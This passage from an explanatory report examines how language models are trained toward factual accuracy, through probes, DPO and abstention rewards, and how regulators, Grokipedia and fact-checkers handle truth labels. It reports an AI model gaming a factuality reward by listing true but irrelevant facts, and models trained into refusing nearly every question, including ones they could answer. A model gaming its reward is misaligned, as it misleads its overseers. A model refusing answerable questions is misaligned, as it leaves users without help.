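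The researchers filtered the claims in each passage and merged the remaining claims into a new passage. The external filter kept a claim if the Wikipedia text supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a small classifier whose input is a model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The researchers trained the probe on claims about a few hundred other subjects, using the external filter's verdicts as labels. If no claims remained, they replaced the passage with a refusal. They also cut every version to the same number of claims so that differences in length couldn't explain the results.

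The table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia did not support, in per cent, when Mistral 7B answered questions about new subjects.

| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.4 | 86.4 | 65.4 |
| Wikipedia text | 45.1 | 65.6 | 43.2 |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 33.1 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Model's text, claims kept at random | 46.6 | 47.9 | 58.9 |
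| Model's text, external filter | 30.5 | 32.5 | 39.1 |
| Model's text, internal filter | 23.4 | 29.1 | 31.2 |

The model's own text with the internal filter gave the lowest rate here and for the two other models tested, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, though in one case by only 0.1 points. But this text was less accurate than the alternatives. Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims that the probe kept in Mistral's biographies, while the external filter by definition kept only supported claims.

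Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a Wikipedia article, though accurate, is full of details the model never learned, and training on them encourages it to make up similar details about other people. Training on a false claim the model has already learned does not have this effect. The internal filter's advantage over the external one was also generally largest on subjects that are rare in web text, which models have learned least about.

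The gains came with a large loss of information. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model refused to write 29% of them, up from 1%. By a rough calculation, the biographies it did write had eight supported claims each instead of 19. Keeping claims at random produced about half the improvement on biographies, so much of the gain came from saying less. The claims that only the probe accepted were also vaguer. For George Washington, they included "He was taught the classics", while only the external filter accepted his birthplace.

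On TriviaQA, a set of questions with short answers, the external filter did slightly better, by 1.9 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama 2. The same software judged whether claims were supported, both in training and in the final test, and it agreed with human labels on about 83% of claims. A training method could therefore score slightly higher by fitting the software's judgments, even where they differ from human labels.

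### Training on pairs

Unlike fine-tuning on good answers alone, preference training also uses bad answers. Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored each biography by the share of its claims that were true, and paired up the biographies of the same person. Each person has 45 possible pairs, which gives up to 13,320 comparisons in total.

They then used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

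L = −log σ(β [log p(c)/p₀(c) − log p(r)/p₀(r)]),

where c is the more accurate answer and r the less accurate one, p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ under the original. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the original. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the accurate answer becomes more probable relative to the other.

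Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. One method compared each claim with Wikipedia. The other, which needed no reference text, turned the claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. The best model trained on these scores made 58% fewer errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers than the standard chat version of Llama 2 of the same size. Only training on the Wikipedia scores both increased correct statements and reduced incorrect ones on both tasks.

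A preferred answer may still contain errors. If one biography has seven true claims out of ten and another has five out of ten, training makes the first more likely, including its three mistakes. The answers also come from the original model, so as training changes the model, they no longer show the mistakes it makes.

### When answering pays

Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own new answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then answers the next questions.

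The scores determine whether the model should guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs 1. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, q, is above 50%. It is 0.4 at 70% confidence and −0.4 at 30%. If errors carry no penalty, the expected score is q, which is never below zero, so even guessing a stranger's birthday is worthwhile.

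Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong on average. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 54 right and six wrong. Without a penalty for errors, answering everything scores higher, by 62 points to 54. When each error loses a point, abstaining on the last 40 scores higher, by 48 to 24, although the model gives eight fewer correct answers. If an error loses λ points, answering raises the expected score when q, the chance of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to adopt this kind of scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all those that reward guessing.

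Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several of these schemes. In each, a correct answer scored 1 and an error scored −1, but the reward for abstaining varied. The table shows results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The second column is derived from the scores, and the rest are percentages of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
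|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model's results were close to what the arithmetic predicts. Moving from the second row to the fourth halved the errors and lost fewer than four correct answers in 100. Whether to go further depends on how much harm an error does.

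### Refusing too much

A penalty for wrong answers can also push a model towards refusing everything. If it is right on 30% of questions, answering them all earns −0.4 on average, so refusing them all scores better, although answering only the easy ones would score better still. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can get stuck at refusing everything. Once a model hardly ever answers, it gets almost no signal that some answers would be right. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks healthy. Within ten training steps in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

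One recommendation is to train the model to answer every question and state a confidence c, with a score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it states 0.7 and 0.70 if it states 1, so the score rewards stating its true accuracy. The developer can then choose a threshold after training and hide answers whose confidence falls below it.

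He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, let the user set the confidence threshold, p, in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is p/(1 − p), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above p. An earlier attempt had failed because the threshold did not affect the model's behavior. He, He and colleagues trace this to a common training step that divides the scores in each group of responses by their standard deviation. If four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions, the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions 1 after this step, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. They dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

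Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a four-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. By our arithmetic, errors fell from about 26 to 10 in every 100 questions, and correct answers fell from about 55 to 41.

### Longer answers

A biography usually mixes true and false claims, so a developer has to decide how to reward the mixture. The obvious reward is the share of claims that web searches support, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a model can exploit it. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how different rewards changed Llama 3.1 8B's results, averaged over six tests. For the last column, another language model chose between the retrained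 model's answers and the original's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward that made answers the most accurate and detailed also made them the least useful. Adding a judgement of overall quality to the reward kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and the answers still contained 23% more supported claims than before. DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The researchers did not have people check any of these results.

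Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so one error lowers the score as much as ten. For Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the claims it lost were mostly errors.

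Under this rule "I don't know" also earns 1, so by the arithmetic above, answering never earns more than declining. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model answering, and when the researchers weakened that penalty, the answers became short and uninformative. Even at the setting they chose, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many little-known subjects. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%.

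Searching for evidence during training is slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the searches with a premade checklist of facts the original model already states correctly.

### Signals of truth inside the model

The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* worked because a model's hidden states carry information about which of its claims are true. Wikipedia supported about 30% of the claims in Mistral's ordinary biographies, but 85.6% of those the probe selected for training. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the truth could be read from hidden states even when the model's answer was false. Researchers disagree about whether such probes detect one general signal or a different one for each task.

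The probe may be detecting something other than truth, such as familiarity. In biographies, the claims that appear most often in a model's training data are usually true, so a probe that measured familiarity would be nearly as accurate. The probe's bias toward vague claims fits this reading. So does an odd result with Llama 2, where the probe rejected every claim from the Wikipedia biographies, though the researchers assumed they were all correct.

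Familiarity is a poor guide to truth when a false claim is popular. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and that confident answers can be wrong. If most pages in a corpus contain the false claim that antibiotics shorten colds, a model trained on that corpus might repeat the claim 19 times out of 20. Tian and colleagues' second method would then score the claim at 0.95, and preference training would make the model more likely to repeat it. To find out what a probe detects, researchers would have to test it on false claims that are widely believed and true claims that are little known, which neither paper did.

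### Beating the average source

Labels from outside the model can correct a myth. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the original model has a 60% probability of saying that antibiotics shorten a cold, a 30% probability of saying that they don't, and a 10% probability of saying "I don't know". Greedy decoding would repeat the myth every time. With rewards of −1 for the myth, 1 for the correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and β = 0.5, the probability of the correct answer rises to 92% and that of the myth falls to 3%. Only a minority of the pages supplied the correct answer, but the label identified it as correct.

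Training on truth labels works directly only for questions somebody has checked. On others, the model has to apply a more general habit, such as giving more weight to the kinds of source the labels favoured. In the earlier invented example, encyclopedic pages were right 95% of the time and the whole mixture only 50%, so a model that learned this habit could do far better than its average source. Some evidence suggests that the training carries over. When Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, errors also fell on three other sets of questions. Mistral's errors in biographies fell from 70.4% to 31.4% after training on plots alone, but it also refused 44.5% of the requests, so caution may have carried over more than better knowledge.

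If the correct answer starts with a probability of zero, multiplying it by any reward leaves it at zero. The probability is seldom exactly zero in practice, but when the corpus lacks a person's birthday, the right date is no more likely than hundreds of wrong ones. A label can teach the model that date but does not help it with the next person's. After memorising thousands of unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues' model still correctly answered only 3.2% of questions about other unknown facts.

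The results from reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made their model answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Its errors had fallen because it withheld answers, not because it knew more. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with a neutral reward for abstaining. When it had to rely on memory, its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% on average over the four sets. When it could read retrieved documents, they rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

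## Who decides what the labels say

It matters who assigns the labels. In the last reward example, labels raised the correct answer about antibiotics from 30% to 92%. If the labeller believed the myth and swapped the two rewards, the same formula would raise the myth from 60% to 97% and lower the correct answer to 1%.

Developers have the most say, because they choose the ratings, thresholds and prompts and can ignore everyone else's judgements. Rating companies and fact-checkers sell or publish judgements that developers may use. Governments write rules and sometimes lists of banned domains, such as those that TildeOpen's developers removed.

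Language models do most of the labelling. Essential AI's teacher model graded about 105 million documents, or roughly 420 for every tagged fact-check that Poynter counted. That model, Qwen2.5, comes from Alibaba, a company subject to Chinese rules on political content. Without human checks of the correctness grades, Essential AI would have had trouble noticing a political slant in them.

### What the law requires

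China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. Article 7, in the English text of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, applies to both pretraining and later training. It requires providers to use "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of that data. The earlier draft, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, had required providers to be able to "ensure" those qualities. No developer could ensure them for a web corpus, and the final text requires only an effort to improve them. Article 4(5) of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also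 calls for effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of what the service generates.

The standards that apply Article 7 are more specific, but they deal mainly with forbidden content. Under TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, providers sample each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The document's list of 31 risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", which include false and harmful information. It lists content that contradicts scientific common sense separately, as a risk for services with special safety needs, such as medical information. A site full of mistaken advice about colds could well pass the 5% test. A national standard that builds on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

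The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this data must be, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page shortens this to "free of errors". What counts as an error depends on the intended purpose. For example, a dataset for training a misinformation detector has to contain false statements, and an error there would be a false statement labelled true.

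The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers factual questions.

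The American rule concerns the answers models give. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, according to the White House's *Preventing Woke AI*, models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A developer could meet this standard with any corpus, as long as post-training or retrieval made the answers accurate. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order as saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) adds that the order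 allows exceptions for national security systems and leaves the details to the White House budget office, which issued guidance in December 2025.

| Rule | What it governs | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 7 | Training data | Effective measures to increase truth and accuracy | In force since August 2023 |
| China, Article 4(5) | Outputs | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability | In force since August 2023 |
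| EU, Article 10(3) | Training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems | As free of errors as possible for the purpose | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US executive order | Answers from models that federal agencies buy | Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | Signed July 2025 |

Of these rules, only China's Article 7 now covers the accuracy of an ordinary chatbot's training data, and the government that issued it also decides what the press may report. A regulator that treats official accounts as true could conclude that the state media in Waight and colleagues' study improve a corpus.

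Some laws require disclosure instead. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to Simpson, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, xAI is suing to block the law on constitutional grounds, including freedom of speech. Such a summary can show where text came from, but not whether the text is accurate.

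### xAI's plan to rewrite human knowledge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced the most ambitious plan for correcting a corpus. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, dates Musk's post to 20 June 2025. The next version of the company's model, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain on the result. Musk's reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that Musk also asked users of X, the social network, for "divisive facts" to train on, meaning statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

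The problem Musk described is real, but the plan would let one model decide what counts as an error for its successor.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, followed on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. According to Musk, Grok reads a page, such as a Wikipedia article, decides "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites it accordingly (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*). He also says that Grok worked through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and researched the rest of the internet to correct them (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*).

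There is no public evidence that the company has carried out the second half of the plan. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, lists public web pages, posts on X, licensed data and user data. It describes text written by the company's own models as serving "targeted training objectives", such as filling gaps in subjects and languages where data is scarce. It doesn't mention a rewritten corpus or Grokipedia, but it is too general to rule out either.

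Grokipedia can reach other companies' models. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) quote a count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

### Grokipedia's sources and accuracy

Much of the first version of Grokipedia was Wikipedia with small changes. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 99.8% of the site in its first days and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. They then compared the two encyclopedias' citations, using the list where Wikipedia's editors rate sources.

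| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite twice as many sources, so each article has more chances to include a bad one. The first two rows don't have this problem. Wikipedia's list also favours Wikipedia, because its editors wrote the list and try to follow it. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia business, though not on this study.) But the combined expert ratings from Lin, Lasser and colleagues gave a similar result. By those ratings, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to sites that score 0.6 or more.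 However, academic sites made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

A poor source can still support a true statement, so accuracy has to be tested separately from source quality. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, using a language model to extract up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and did not settle the other 19.1%. This test counts any correction of Wikipedia as an error, but a second check against 133 other selected sites found almost the same share of contradicted claims, 1.7%.

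These figures suggest that plain errors are rare on well-covered subjects. They are weaker evidence about details, since ten claims are a small part of an article that averages 7,376 words. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of Adair, about one every 175 words, and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. Another Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball manager of the same name. One biography can't give an error rate for the site, and Adair founded PolitiFact, which had already criticised Grokipedia. But few other people could have found those errors, because most of the facts aren't in any reference work. An automated checker would have marked many of the claims "not enough information".

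Errors also remained when Grokipedia stopped updating. DiResta and Robertson found no edit decisions after late April 2026 and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Weeks after SpaceX listed on the stock market in June, the article on the company still didn't mention it. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. The public log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it showed some accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles still contained them. A developer could not rely on a log like this to undo a rewriter's mistakes.

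Political slant is separate from accuracy. Musk accuses Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and there is some evidence for it. Paoli cites a 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 politicians' biographies in the two encyclopedias. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. The more conservative the politician, the further right the biography moved, while the most liberal Democrats' biographies moved left. Grokipedia seems to describe politicians in their own terms rather than favour one party. Outside American politics, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found mostly small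 differences in how favourably the two encyclopedias treat people and organisations.

Even if Grokipedia were more accurate, one company would still control it. Ryan McGrady, a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls it "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Wikipedia's editors make mistakes and have biases too, but they argue in public and anyone can see what they changed.

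### Are raters and fact-checkers biased?

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called fact-checkers "too politically biased". Two months earlier Brendan Carr, then a member of the US communications regulator, had made a similar charge against NewsGuard in a letter to Meta and three other technology companies.

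Part of the charge of bias against fact-checkers is hard to dismiss. They choose which claims to examine, so they could treat one side unfairly even if every verdict were correct. Media Bias/Fact Check gives points for political neutrality in its credibility score, though neutrality is different from accuracy. Fact-checkers also make mistakes. In an article on Grokipedia, PolitiFact wrongly accused the site of an error about the order of the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact removed the passage 23 days later and published a correction.

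An unbiased fact-checker would flag one side more often if that side shared more falsehoods. So although critics often point out that fact-checkers and platforms penalise conservatives more, that doesn't by itself show bias. Testing for bias requires a standard of accuracy that the accused raters did not set.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh and colleagues used ordinary people's ratings of news sites. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election and found that those who had shared pro-Trump hashtags were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump group had also shared many more links to low-quality sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites. This is good evidence that the imbalance doesn't come entirely from liberal raters.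 Still, wide disagreement over some sites, such as the Chicago Tribune, suggests that some ratings are unfair.

### Crowd-sourced notes

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system modelled on X's Community Notes, in which users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them as helpful or not. X publishes the method that decides which notes to show. In its basic form, it models the rating that user u gives note n as

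r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the program infers from the ratings. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X generally shows a note if i_n reaches about 0.40.

Suppose two camps have viewpoints of 1 and −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.3. A note that 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second find helpful has a viewpoint of 0.4 and an i_n of only 0.2, so it stays hidden. A note that 75% of each camp finds helpful has an i_n of 0.45 and appears. If the first camp supplied nine in ten of the ratings, the partisan note would score higher in a simple vote, by 82% to 75%.

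This is a sensible way to reduce correlated errors, because people who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake. But it cannot correct a myth that both camps believe. Fewer than one in ten notes ever appear, and an accurate note will stay hidden if one camp dislikes it.

The notes that do appear have a fairly good record. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The political imbalance also persists. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though fact-checkers did not choose the posts. But crowds still rely on professionals. Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes cite fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier studies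 had reported. If fact-checking organisations lose their funding, the notes will probably get worse.

For a corpus developer, notes have the same main weakness as fact-checks, which is that they cover a tiny and unusual set of claims. People write notes for popular social media posts, so a web page such as a parenting page from 2004 won't have one.

### Settled, changed and contested claims

Much of the argument over who should decide concerns claims that don't fit a true-or-false label. By contrast, the claim that viruses cause colds is settled. Raters of any political view could check it against the same evidence, and a developer can label it without taking a side.

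The status of the health page's peanut advice has changed. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave this advice for high-risk children in 2000 and withdrew it in 2008 for lack of evidence. Du Toit and colleagues (2015) then reported a trial in which 640 high-risk infants either ate peanut products regularly or avoided them. At age five, 17.2% of those who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten them. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended introducing peanuts early to high-risk children.

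A careful fact-checker in 2004 would have marked the page's advice as correct and might have flagged a page that recommended the opposite. A developer who deleted the flagged page would have removed the view that turned out to be right. Claims like this need labels with a date and a reference to the evidence, so that someone can find and change the labels later.

More evidence might not resolve disagreements about values. Whether school vaccine mandates raise vaccination rates is a factual question, but whether the state should impose them also depends on how one weighs public health against parents' freedom. Accuracy labels can't settle such questions, and they can miss slant. Saeed and Razniewski had models write encyclopedia articles as a neutral, left-leaning or conservative author. On Dutch colonial history, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6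 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones. Yet within any one model and topic, the precision of any two versions differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. A fact-checker could pass both the left-leaning and the conservative version, and a developer who chose between them would be making a political choice.

### Removing a dispute or labelling it

Removing disputed text is simple, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether the text is true. It makes most sense for spam or copied propaganda that adds no information. But the model then learns less about the dispute, as with TildeOpen's Russian filter. An assistant trained without the old peanut advice would be less able to explain to a grandparent why the advice changed.

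Keeping the text and labelling it "disputed" preserves that knowledge, but the label could fail as Slocum and colleagues' notices did, unless the rest of the corpus shows what the label means.

A more promising method is to put the dispute into the text. "Keep peanuts away from small children" is outdated, but "in 2000, American paediatricians advised parents of high-risk children to avoid peanuts until the age of three" will always be true. "Trials of zinc lozenges have had conflicting results" is accurate today, and a developer can revise it when better trials appear. A sentence can accurately report who supports vaccine mandates and why without endorsing them. The model can learn such sentences through ordinary prediction, without having to interpret a tag. The drawback is that somebody has to write them, with all the risks of rewriting, and has to represent each side fairly.

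Somebody also has to decide which disputes are real. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* criticizes Grokipedia for giving discredited researchers and retracted papers a prominent place in its treatment of vaccines and autism, which makes a settled question look open. The zinc claim should be labeled "disputed" because good trials disagree, but the claim that vaccines cause autism should not, because large studies in several countries have found no link, however many web pages assert one.
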